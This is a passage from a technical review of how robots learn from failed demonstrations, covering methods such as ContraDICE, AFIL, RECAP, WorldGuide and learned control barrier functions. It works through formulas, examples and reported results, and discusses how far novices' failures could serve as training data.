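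The pole experiment is unusual in using genuine failures by novices. Kalinowska and colleagues took three of the best attempts by each of 24 people as positive demonstrations and three of each person's early failures as negative ones. A controller trained on only the positive attempts kept the pole upright slightly longer on average than the people had, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06). A controller trained on both kinds did far better than the people, and better than the first controller. Part of the improvement may come from training on more attempts, since the failures were added to the successes.

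In one test, a simulated arm had to wipe a surface without touching an object on it. After five positive demonstrations, it sometimes hit the object. After two negative ones, it rarely did, but it left much of the surface unwiped. After three positive and two negative demonstrations, also five in total, it never came too close to the object in ten trials, and it covered the whole surface in the median trial. The negative demonstrations in this test deliberately showed where not to go.

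### Finding a path between the two sets

Hertel and Ahmadzadeh's method, which learned to get around an obstacle from a single collision, can use successes as well. Hertel and Ahmadzadeh average the successful paths and the failed ones separately, then look for the path that minimises:

(distance from successful average)² − w × (distance from failed average)² + roughness

Each squared distance is divided by the variance of the recordings at that moment, so a deviation counts for more where the recordings agree. The person can also specify points the path must pass through.

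The weight w is the distance between the two averages at each moment. Where the averages are equal, w is 0 and the failures have no effect, so a failed attempt that began well does not push the robot away from that beginning. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticises methods that treat every step of a failure as equally undesirable. Its method, CHALIDE, searches for the point where a failed attempt diverged from a successful strategy and concentrates the penalty there.

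Suppose that at one moment the successful paths have an average height of 0 and the failed ones 0.5, in units that give both sets a variance of 1. Then w is 0.5, and without the roughness term the best height is −0.5, which is below the successes, while the failures are above them. If the failures average 1.5 instead, w is 1.5 and the formula has no best height. The score keeps improving as the path moves farther away, unless the roughness term or a required point limits how far it can go. Because w is a distance, it changes with the unit of measurement.

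One of Hertel and Ahmadzadeh's examples shows why more successes would not always replace failures. Two demonstrations avoided an obstacle that the robot could not detect, and two hit it. Given only the successes, the method produced a path that ran between them and into the obstacle. The path went around the obstacle when the method used the failures too. However, the failures have to cover the obstacle's edges, or the new path may hit a part that no demonstration touched.

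They also tested the method on a real arm. After recording four successful reaching movements, they put a box in the way and relabelled as failures the movements that would now hit it. The new paths avoided the box from all four starting points. In another task, the arm learned to push a drawer shut from two good demonstrations and two bad ones, in which the hand lifted before the drawer closed. These tests show that the method can work, but there were too few trials to estimate how often it does.

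### Offline imitation with good and bad recordings

Path averages are of little use when thousands of recordings show many ways of doing a task. UNIQ can handle such collections, but it has no labelled successes to copy. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) adds labelled successes with a method called ContraDICE. It trains the policy without practice on the task, using a few good recordings, a few bad ones and a large unlabelled collection.

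ContraDICE compares how often the policy, the good data and the bad data visit each state-action pair. It minimises:

D(policy ‖ good) − α × D(policy ‖ bad)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. The policy should therefore resemble the good data and differ from the bad data, and α sets how much differing from the bad data matters. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex if α is at most 1, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

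The same objective can be written using a score for each state-action pair:

score = log(share of good data / share of all data) − α × log(share of bad data / share of all data)

"All data" means the good and unlabelled recordings together. Suppose α is 0.5 and three different actions each make up 1% of all data:

- A careful grasp makes up 4% of the good data and 1% of the bad, so it scores 1.39.
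- Reaching for the cup makes up 4% of both, so it scores 0.69.
- Letting go too early makes up 1% of the good data and 4% of the bad, so it scores −0.69.

Reaching keeps a positive score even though it is as common in the bad data as in the good data. With α = 1 its score would be 0, and a larger α would make it negative.

Two classifiers estimate these ratios. The algorithm uses the scores to learn a value function, Q, and then clones the good and unlabelled recordings, giving more weight to actions with a higher Q. Bad behaviour therefore affects the policy mainly by changing which recorded actions it copies.

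Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 simulated datasets covering running, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. Each dataset had one demonstration labelled good, 10 or 25 labelled bad, and a large unlabelled mixture. The table shows average scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Every method in the table also used the unlabelled mixture.

| Method | Labelled good data | Labelled bad data | Average score |
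|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the mixture | No | No | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL | Yes | No | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without bad data | Yes | No | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | No | Yes | 19.5 |
| DWBC, adapted for bad data | Yes | Yes | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Yes | Yes | 94.1 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of ContraDICE, which differ by 15 points. The benefit varied a lot. Bad data raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1 on one version of a task that involves moving an object by hand, but hardly changed it on one version of a door-opening task, where the score was already at the expert's level. Adapted DWBC, a method that weights data with a classifier, did poorly, which shows that bad data can be useless or harmful if the algorithm handles it badly.

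Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad demonstrations help about as much as one good one. Their method, ContraDICE, reached its best performance with one good demonstration and ten bad ones, whereas it needed three to five good ones when it had no bad ones. When good demonstrations were plentiful, a method that discards recordings unconnected to good data sometimes did better on the running tasks than ContraDICE trained without bad data.

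This result may not apply to novices' failures. The "bad" recordings came from random, half-trained or cloned policies, from people, or from less complete kitchen demonstrations. Many were probably mediocre attempts at the right task, so the tests mostly measure how well a method separates expert behaviour from worse attempts. Except in the kitchen tasks, the unlabelled mixture also contained 30 or 100 expert demonstrations. The bad recordings may have helped largely by making these easier to identify, and a home user with one success and ten failures would not have these extra expert demonstrations.

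*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses whole recordings marked as unsafe to learn a separate cost, which the policy has to keep low while it performs the task. The method therefore doesn't have to trade good data against bad in a single score.

### Which failures help a real robot?

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, kept the successful demonstrations fixed and varied where the failures came from. They used them to adapt Robometer, a pretrained model that watches a robot and estimates its progress from 0 to 1. The failures came from four sources:

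- people guiding the arm through deliberate mistakes
- the robot's own unsuccessful rollouts
- videos of people failing on purpose with their own hands
- scripted errors in a simulated copy of the scene

The adapted models then provided rewards for a real arm as it practised removing a lid, pouring from a cup and stacking cups. The arm succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original Robometer and in 60% to 73.3% with the adapted versions, with the hand-guided failures giving the best result. Each average covers 60 trials, so the differences between the adapted versions could be due to chance, but the gap between 40% and 73.3% is unlikely to be.

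A poor reward can make a policy worse with practice. In cup stacking, the policy's success rate fell from 45% to 5% after it practised with the original Robometer. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the reward model estimated that the task was about half done before the robot had moved anything.

More failures did not always help. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also checked how well each reward model ranked 250 recorded attempts by other policies. Ten of the robot's own rollouts per task improved the ranking about as much as five hand-guided recordings, but 20 rollouts made it worse than it was without adaptation. Training also ran longer on the larger datasets, which may have caused the decline.

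The robot trials did not include a reward model adapted on the successes alone, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the failures. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes a reward that needs no failures. It learns how a scene normally changes during successful attempts, then lowers the reward when the observed change differs in direction or size. This can catch mistakes that nobody has recorded. But a safe new route around the glass also differs from the successful attempts, so it could lose reward as a collision would.

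## How do large pretrained robot policies use failures?

Large pretrained policies can use failures in three main ways. They can steer away from actions that a model of failure predicts, train on actions labeled good or bad and then be asked for good ones, or learn from a person who takes over after the robot has gone wrong. Steering away from predicted failures raised a real arm's success rate from 50% to 92% on a simple task. But almost all the failures in this research are the robot's own, and novices' failures may not work as well.

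### Steering away from predicted failures

A policy trained only on successes has no information about which nearby actions fail. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) adds this information with a method called AFIL (Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning). AFIL gives the vision-language-action model π0.5 two action generators, which share the network that processes images and instructions. One generator trains on successful attempts and the other on failed ones. The failed attempts come from running a pretrained policy.

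π0.5 uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also turns random noise into a movement step by step. At each step, AFIL combines the adjustments that the two generators predict:

adjustment = v(success) − λ · v(failure)

λ = α · (1 − cos(v(success), v(failure)))

The cosine is 1 when the two predictions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The constant α sets the overall strength. This approach, called negative guidance, comes from image generation, where it keeps unwanted content out of a picture.

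Suppose the success generator predicts a move of one unit to the right, or (1, 0). If the failure generator predicts (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8. With α = 1, λ is 0.2 and the result is (0.84, −0.12), which is close to the success generator's prediction. If the failure generator instead predicts (0, 1), straight up, λ is 1 and the result is (1, −1), so the robot moves down as well as right. The guidance is therefore weak when successful and failed attempts are similar, as they often are during the first reach, and becomes stronger when they differ.

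Zheng and colleagues tested AFIL on five simulated tasks, with 150 trials per task. The table shows success rates in percent, and each column adds something to the setup in the previous one.

| Task | Successes only | + corrected failures | + fixed guidance | + adaptive guidance (AFIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Lift peg upright | 70.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
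| Pull cube to target | 60.0 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 98.0 |
| Place bowl, then spoon | 38.6 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 56.7 |
| Place can, then banana | 39.3 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |

The corrected failures, in which a motion planner completed the task after the robot failed, raised the average success rate from 56% to 70%. Adaptive guidance raised it to 80%. With too much guidance (α = 5), success at stacking cubes fell to 76.0%, about the same as without guidance.

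Zheng and colleagues tested the same trained model with and without guidance on a real arm that had to pick up a yellow cube. It succeeded in 46 of 50 trials with guidance and 25 of 50 without. The gap is too large to be chance, and only the guidance differed, but this was one easy task. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark where π0.5 already succeeded 96.9% of the time, AFIL reached 98.4%.

### Labelling actions and requesting good ones

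Quality conditioning uses one policy instead of two generators. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a version called RECAP, developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain before success. Every step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty at the end.
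3. The algorithm calculates the advantage of each action, which measures whether the following steps went better or worse than expected.
4. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of them, with the label as an extra input.
5. At run time, the robot always receives the positive label.

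The advantage is:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + V(state after N steps) − V(current state)

Suppose a robot carrying a cup is 100 steps from success, so V is −100. If V is −80 ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten. If the cup instead slips and V falls to −150 over those ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 150 + 100 = −60. A failed attempt can therefore contain positive labels for a good grasp and negative ones for the slip. This is a form of credit assignment, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the value function.

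In the earlier example, where seven people lift a cup and three push it into the shelf edge, a request for positive actions should make the policy lift the cup almost every time if the labels are correct. Giving the pushes a weight of zero would have the same effect, but the policy could not then learn other things from those recordings, such as what the shelf looks like up close.

The resulting model, π\*0.6, made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Compared with a version trained only on demonstrations of each task, it completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and it failed about half as often. Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

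It is unclear how much the failures contributed, because the attempts also supplied new successes. The most relevant comparison is with a policy trained on the same data using advantage-weighted regression, which gives little weight to low-advantage actions. That policy had a reasonable success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts but was much slower than π\*0.6.

Labels do not always help. Zheng and colleagues also tried a single generator that received the word "success" or "failure" before each instruction. Its average success rate on their five tasks was 66%, compared with 70% when they used only successes and corrected failures. One possible reason is that each label covered a whole attempt, so a good reach was labeled a failure if the robot then dropped the object. π\*0.6 had also been trained with advantage labels during pretraining, which used tens of thousands of hours of data.

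### Taking over from a failed state

If a person takes over after the robot has gone wrong and completes the task, the recording pairs the bad state with a useful action, which a recording of the failure alone does not. This resembles DAgger, except that the person controls the robot instead of labelling its states afterwards.

In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with ordinary demonstrations on two real tasks: stacking two blocks and placing a block in a small basket. They first trained π0.5 on a shared set of successful demonstrations. They then trained one copy on more demonstrations from normal starting positions, and another on recordings of an operator completing the task after the robot had missed a grasp, dropped a block or placed it inaccurately. Both copies got equal amounts of additional data and training, and each was tested in 50 trials per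 task.

The copy trained on corrections did better on both tasks. Its average success rate was 7 percentage points higher, a relative gain of 8.9%, which implies about 86% versus 79%. With 100 trials per copy, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

In simulation, Zheng and colleagues trained one policy on 1,500 successes and another on 750 successes plus 750 failures that a motion planner had corrected. The mixed data raised the success rate from 60.0% to 82.5% at pulling a cube, from 39.3% to 46.0% at placing a can and a banana, and from 71.3% to 74.0% at stacking cubes.

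Even expert corrections have limits. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the robot's movement, that experts' interventions vary in quality, and that they do little for subtler aspects of performance such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leave the robot to refine the details through its own practice.

Failures can also show which expert data to train on. RoboFailAtlas consists mainly of 124,354 simulated runs of π0.5, more than two thirds of them failures. Zhao and colleagues used labels on these runs to find the actions that π0.5 often got wrong, then trained it further on expert recordings of those actions. Its success rate across five simulated tasks rose from 38.0% to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% after training on randomly chosen expert segments. However, training on the random segments worked better on one task.

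### Learning the boundary between success and failure

A gripper that closes just beside a cup and then lifts makes almost the same movement as one that grasps it. A world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, may predict that the cup will rise in both cases if it was trained only on successes. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to distinguish such cases by predicting a numerical summary of future camera images.

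In the first stage of training, the world model learns to predict what happens in both successful and failed attempts. Some failures come from simulations that the researchers disturbed by moving objects, adding noise to the controls or scripting errors. The rest come from policies that had not finished training, which tend to fail in less obvious ways, such as letting go of an object slightly early.

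The second stage pairs each successful segment with the most similar-looking failed segment from the same task, taken from around the moment when the failure began. If d is a weighted distance between the two predicted futures, the extra loss is:

loss = max(0, 0.7 − d)

A pair with d = 0.2 adds 0.5 to the loss, so training pushes the predictions apart, while a pair with d = 0.9 adds nothing. If the paired segments weren't similar, the model could separate successes from failures by irrelevant differences, such as the position of the table.

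In the third stage, the world model stays fixed while the policy trains. The policy's loss is the usual cloning loss plus 0.1 times the distance between the future the world model predicts for the policy's action and the future seen in a successful demonstration. The robot doesn't need the world model after training, so the world model doesn't slow it down.

Across five sets of simulated tests, adding failures to the first stage raised success by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points over using successes alone, and the matched pairs added another 0.6 to 2.7 points. On a real robot, WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 trials across three tasks that required precise placement, compared with 7 of 60 for π0.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

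### Would novices' failures work too?

None of these results shows the effect of learning from human failures. AFIL learned from the robot's own failed attempts, and so did RISE when it reused its rollouts. The corrections in RoboFailAtlas started from the robot's mistakes. π\*0.6 also learned from its own attempts. Its pretraining data included unsuccessful episodes, but no experiment isolates their effect. WorldGuide's failures came from disturbed simulations and partly trained policies. People supplied successful demonstrations, corrections and labels.

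AFIL would work with novices' failures only if those failures differed from the successes mainly where the novices go wrong. A robot trained on expert demonstrations moves much like the expert until it makes a mistake. A novice, however, may move jerkily from the start. The two generators would then produce different actions even while the novice was doing the right thing, and guidance would push the robot away from the novice's style. The robot would also have to be prone to the same mistakes as the novices, since steering it away from errors it never makes would not help.

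Quality conditioning seems better suited to novice data, because it can label a good grasp as positive even if the attempt later fails. But it compares each action with what usually follows from that state, so in states that only novices reach, a poor action may get a positive label because the other actions there were worse. RECAP also marks every correction as positive, and every demonstration in the first round of training on a new task. Those labels are reasonable for experts but would have to change for novices.

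Corrections require someone who can rescue the attempt, and a novice who has just dropped a cup may well drop it again. WorldGuide pairs a success with a failure only if the failure begins at nearly the same step, within half the length of a planned movement (four steps on LIBERO). A novice who takes twice as long as the expert would reach the same stage too late to match, so the method would need to match attempts by progress instead of time.

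### Can a vision-language model provide the labels?

All these methods require labels showing which attempts succeeded. A simulator can produce them automatically, but on a real robot someone has to watch, and many researchers now use a vision-language model for this. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, on which guessing scores 0.50.

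The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. It came out in 2025, so newer models may do better. Accuracy depended mainly on what the model had to see. Models did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved, and badly when they had to judge contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks.

Unstaged failures during human teleoperation were the hardest to recognise. The two sources that contain them had the lowest average scores across all the models, at 0.52 and 0.57, compared with 0.72 for one source in which people made mistakes on purpose. The gap doesn't show that human accidents are inherently harder to recognise, because the tasks also differed and some of the failures in one of the teleoperation sources were robot faults. But it means good results on staged failures are a poor guide to how well a model will label a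 novice's attempts.

Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the second-best model, and found that it tended to label attempts as successful when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. More reasoning did not seem to help, since the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

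When a model is biased towards predicting success, its success labels are least reliable when success is rare. Suppose a model recognises 90% of successes but only 64% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, the model will label about 85 as successes, and only about four of those will be wrong. If a novice succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the model will label about 47 as successes, and about 29 of those will be failures.

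AFIL would then train its success generator on the 29 failures, so the robot would learn to repeat them. Successes with the wrong label would go to the failure generator, and guidance would steer the robot away from them. In RECAP, the value function might learn to count a cup lying beside the shelf as a success, and the actions that put it there would get positive labels. Collecting more attempts would not solve this if the model keeps mislabeling the same near miss.

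Specialised training does not reliably help either. Five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures all scored below the general models they were built from, although two of the gaps were negligible. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, labelled 28 of 30 successes in one source as failures. A specialised model can still do very well on data similar to what it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues' reward model reached a balanced accuracy of 97.6% on simulated runs from the same source as its training data, while four existing reward models scored between 51% and 71% on those runs. Anyone who relies on automatic labels therefore needs to check a sample by hand from their own robot and tasks.

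Cropping the video to the area that determines the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from 0.773 to 0.797 without further training. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal whether a peg is in place, but the models received only images and the instruction.

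## How can failures be turned into safety limits?

A robot can learn from failures which states are unsafe, then use that knowledge to correct its actions as it runs or to avoid learning risky ones. In one simulated task, a learned safety filter reduced how often a robot arm toppled a block from 31% of runs to zero. But the filter learned from risky pushes that researchers made on purpose, and there is almost no evidence yet from novices' real failures. Learned limits are also guaranteed only under conditions that home recordings rarely meet.

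### Correcting an action before the robot takes it

Most methods for learning from failures change the policy. A control barrier function leaves the policy alone and corrects its actions while the robot is running. The function, h, is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. A filter allows an action only if it meets this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

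The constant α is positive, so the robot can approach the boundary quickly when it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer. At the boundary, h is 0 and must not decrease.

Suppose a cup must stay at least 2 centimetres from a glass. We can set h to the distance in centimetres minus 2, and α to 1 per second. At a distance of 12 centimetres, h is 10 and the cup may approach the glass at up to 10 centimetres a second. At 5 centimetres, the limit is 3 centimetres a second. If the cup is only 1 centimetre away, h is −1 and the cup has to retreat at 1 centimetre a second or faster.

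When the policy's action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that doesn't. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α · h(x)

Here x is the state, u is the action, f(x) is how the state would change without any action, and g(x)u is the effect of the action. The left-hand side of the condition is the rate of change of h. If the policy moves the cup towards the glass at 8 centimetres a second and sideways at 4, the filter changes nothing when the cup is 12 centimetres from the glass. At 5 centimetres, it cuts the approach to 3 centimetres a second and keeps the sideways movement. A robot that starts in the safe region and always meets the condition stays in that region.

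The function can't depend on distance alone if the robot takes time to stop. A wheelchair moving at 1 metre a second that can slow by at most 0.5 metres a second every second needs a metre to stop. If it is 60 centimetres from a wall, it will hit the wall whatever the filter does. The function therefore has to take speed into account and be negative in every state from which a crash is unavoidable. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter can have no permitted action when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors. They derive ways to check for this in advance, but only for systems with linear dynamics.

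An engineer can write the barrier function h by hand for a cup and a glass. For a cluttered kitchen, or for a user's sense of how close is too close, h has to be learned from data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) learns it from safe recordings alone. The method requires h to be positive at the recorded states and negative in a thin layer around the region those states cover. This avoids the need for crashes, but the layer marks places as unsafe simply because the expert never went there. Failures could show where the danger actually starts. Without them, if the expert always drove a wheelchair down the middle of a wide corridor, the filter would keep the chair away from the sides, even where there is plenty of room.

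### Finding the unsafe part of a failed attempt

*Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, a 2021 paper by Prabhakar and Billard, proposed learning safety limits from wheelchair users' own attempts, including failed ones. The user labels each whole attempt as safe, barely safe or failed, but does not have to mark when it went wrong, so the method has to find the unsafe states in the failed attempts by itself.

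It does this with slack variables, which let a condition be broken at a cost. Suppose a wheelchair moves along a corridor with positions numbered from 0 to 5. One safe run covers positions 0 to 3, and one failed run covers positions 0 to 5 and ends in a collision. A simplified version of the problem is to find an h that meets these conditions with as little total slack, ξ, as possible:

- h(x) ≥ 1, for every position x in the safe run
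- h(x) ≤ −1 + ξ(x), with ξ(x) ≥ 0, for every position x in the failed run

Positions 0 to 3 appear in both runs. The safe run requires h to be at least 1 there, so the failed run's condition can hold only with a slack of 2 at each. Positions 4 and 5 need no slack because no safe run contradicts their failure label. As a result, h is negative only at 4 and 5. The slack handles credit assignment by relaxing the failure condition wherever the failed run overlaps a safe one.

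Position 4 may have been harmless, though. If the chair could still have turned away from the wall there, only position 5 was unsafe. The two runs are not enough to tell, but another safe run that reached position 4 would correct the mistake.

The same problem could be much worse with novices, who often take unusual routes. Suppose a failed run passes through 200 states, and a safe run visited only the first 50. The method will treat the other 150 as unsafe, even if the mistake happened in the last ten. It can also treat unsafe behavior as safe. Suppose the state records only position, and the chair passes position 4 slowly in a safe run but much too fast in a failed one. The method will treat position 4 as safe because the safe run visited it, and the filter will allow it at any speed.

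Labeling some attempts as barely safe lets users choose their own margin. In the corridor example, states from these attempts might have to reach an h of only 0.2 instead of 1. A cautious user could then set the filter to keep h above 0.5, which rules out states that appeared only in barely safe attempts, while another user could allow anything above 0. The label doesn't show whether the person steered close to the wall by mistake or by choice.

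The only evidence for the method is a two-dimensional simulation with one obstacle. Prabhakar and Billard planned wheelchair tests but had not done them. Prabhakar's project page, *Learning Information-based Task Representations*, describes the method as a way to guarantee safety when combined with a learned policy, but gives no wheelchair results.

Their follow-up, *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022), is a proposal without experiments. It suggests that people will accept more risk as they get used to a robot, and that they could update the filter by relabelling old recordings instead of making new ones. The robot would ask mainly about recordings near the current boundary, where opinions are most likely to have changed. It could also replay other users' attempts and ask only for labels, which would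 save time for someone who finds driving difficult.

*TraCeS* (2025), a newer method, has been tested more, although only in simulation. It also starts from safe and unsafe labels on whole attempts, and learns how much each moment contributed to a violation. Its policies stayed within the safety limit on most of the benchmark tasks, although the method was not given the limit or how much each action counted towards it. It also needed far fewer labelled attempts than a rival method given equally little information.

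### Limits taught by end users

Deliberately crashing a robot to teach it about crashes is dangerous when the robot is holding a knife or hot coffee. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, avoid this with a method called SECURE. Users supply ordinary demonstrations of the task, which SECURE assumes are safe throughout, and examples of "near-dangerous" states. For instance, someone can hold an arm too close to a stationary robot. If the near-dangerous states completely surround the dangerous ones, a robot that never enters a near-dangerous state cannot reach a dangerous one.

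SECURE trains a neural network to make h positive in the safe states and negative in the near-dangerous ones. When the robot runs, the filter works as follows:

1. It samples a batch of actions from the policy and predicts the state that each would lead to.
2. It keeps the actions that meet the barrier condition.
3. If too few remain, it samples again, allowing more variation in the directions that seemed unsafe.
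4. It averages the remaining actions and uses the average if that is also safe. Otherwise, it uses the safe action closest to the average.

Averaging keeps the robot working on its task, whereas a safe action chosen at random might move the cup away from the glass but also away from the shelf.

Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with behaviour cloning and with AIRL, an inverse reinforcement learning method that supplied the policy for SECURE's filter. In the first task, a simulated car had to cross an area where 16 other cars moved at random. In the second, a simulated arm had to push a tall block without toppling it. In the third, a real arm cut tofu while a person's arm got in the way. The table shows percentages of runs.

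| Task | Outcome | Cloning | AIRL | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic (simulated) | Success | 17.9 | 46.8 | 49.2 |
| | Collision | 65.7 | 75.4 | 4.2 |
| Pushing a block (simulated) | Success | 22.7 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| | Block toppled | 72.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Cutting tofu (real) | Success | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| | Knife touched arm | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Success and danger are separate measures, so a run in which the robot cut both the tofu and the arm counts as both. The filter made the robot much safer in all three tasks without lowering its success rate. However, the tofu results come from only ten runs per method, and even with no contacts in ten runs, the true contact rate could still be as high as about one in four.

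All of the unsafe data was deliberately selected or staged, rather than recorded from accidents. In traffic, a program picked out near-dangerous states by the distance between cars. For the block, the researchers deliberately pushed too high, too fast or both. For the tofu, they moved an arm around the knife under safety precautions. These results support learning from such examples, but they provide little evidence about learning from recordings in which a novice lost control.

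### How much did the learned boundary contribute?

Tests with mislabeled data raise doubts about why SECURE works. Yang and colleagues reversed some of the safe and unsafe labels to imitate inexperienced users' mistakes. With half the labels reversed, the car collided in only 5.3% of runs, compared with 3.3% with correct labels in the same set of tests. They take this as a sign of robustness.

SECURE's training data contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, so reversing half of the labels at random removes all information about which states are dangerous. If a filter trained on those labels still prevents most collisions, it cannot be relying on an accurate boundary. Some of the benefit may come from how the filter samples and averages actions. When the researchers removed the extra variation in step 3, the car's collision rate rose by 68 percentage points, even though the learned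 boundary was the same.

The block task was more sensitive to bad labels. With only 10% of the labels reversed, the arm toppled the block in 17% of runs, and its success rate fell from 99% to 78%.

The filter could also fail when there were too few unsafe examples. With one near-dangerous state for every four safe ones, the function for the traffic task classed every test state as safe, and the car collided in 74% of runs, about as often as without the filter. In the block task, the filter still worked at that ratio but not at one in ten. Home robots could have the same problem, since they will probably record many more safe moments than dangerous ones.

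Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to serve coffee. Each guided the arm through the task five times. The robot replayed the movement and stopped at four points, where the person showed which arm positions and cup angles felt safe or unsafe. The session took less than an hour. Later, the participants reached for a book as the robot put down the coffee, then rated each run.

Yang and colleagues trained two versions each of the policy and the safety function, one on a single person's data and one on everyone's. A shared policy with a personal safety function got the highest ratings, with 35.4 out of 42 for safety. The other combinations scored between 31.3 and 35.3, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With the shared safety function, one participant felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face, while another found it too cautious.

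The study shows that people without robotics training can teach a safety limit in under an hour without an accident. It did not test the robot without the filter, so the ratings do not show how much safer the filter made the robot.

### Learning from collisions without copying them

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* uses collisions that actually occurred, but they come from a robot driving around a simulated room under a trained policy. The method uses them to train only the value functions, by expectile regression as in RISE. It has no filter that checks actions while the robot is moving.

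Collisions can still affect the policy, because it learns by weighted cloning. Each successful action gets this weight:

weight = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Suppose two successful drives pass the same corner, one very close to the wall and the other well clear of it. If other drives hit the wall just after passing that close, Q will be lower for the close pass. If Q − V is −1 for the close pass and 1 for the clear one, the weights are 0.37 and 2.72, so the safer action counts more than seven times as much. The policy therefore learns less from successes that came close to a collision.

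The training data contained nine successful steps for every step from a drive that ended in a collision. When training the value functions, the researchers reduced the share of collision data to 1.5% so that the robot would not become too cautious. They tested the policies on 50 routes in each of three simulated rooms and repeated the tests. The table shows the average results in percent.

| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
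|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 82.2 | 13.1 | 4.7 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, all data mixed | 80.8 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, successes only | 83.3 | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| Collisions in the value functions only | 85.3 | 10.9 | 3.8 |

The third row is the best comparison for judging what the collisions added, since both methods use the same algorithm. The collision rate fell by 1.4 percentage points, or six or seven fewer collisions in 450 drives. The rate varied by more than that between repeated tests, so the difference could be due to chance. The new method did have the lowest rate in all three rooms, including the most difficult one, where it collided in 25.3% of drives compared with 27.4%.

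The difference from plain mixing is larger, at 3.9 points, and suggests that using collisions carelessly does more harm than leaving them out. However, plain mixing both let the policy train on collisions and gave them a larger share of the data for the value functions, and the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the extra collisions.

The researchers also ran the policies, without further training, on a wheeled robot in three indoor settings and on a four-legged robot in another. In the runs they describe, the new method reached its goals without a collision and avoided a pedestrian who stepped out suddenly, while the other methods collided or got stuck. The researchers report no counts of trials or collisions, so these runs show that the policy can work on real robots but not how often it does.

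### What a guarantee requires

A learned barrier function can lower the collision rate without guaranteeing that the robot will avoid every collision. Its formula guarantees only that the robot stays in states where the function, h, is positive. If the learned h is positive in a state where the cup hits the glass, the filter will allow the collision.

Robey and colleagues prove what else is needed when h comes from data. The recorded states have to be close enough together that nothing dangerous can lie between them. If h is at most −γ at every sampled unsafe state, and changes by at most L per metre, it is certain to be negative throughout the region only if every point in it lies within this distance of a sample:

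distance < γ / L

With γ = 0.3 and L = 10, the distance must be less than 3 centimetres. At about 33 samples per metre in each direction, a one-metre line needs 33 samples and a one-metre square about 1,100. Seven joints with 33 values each would give about 43 billion combinations. Demonstrations help by limiting the region that needs sampling, but the proof then covers only that region.

The proof also requires evidence that the robot always has a safe action available, which Robey and colleagues take from the expert's recorded actions. They advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from danger. A novice's collision can help locate the boundary, but someone still has to demonstrate or calculate how the robot can return to safety.

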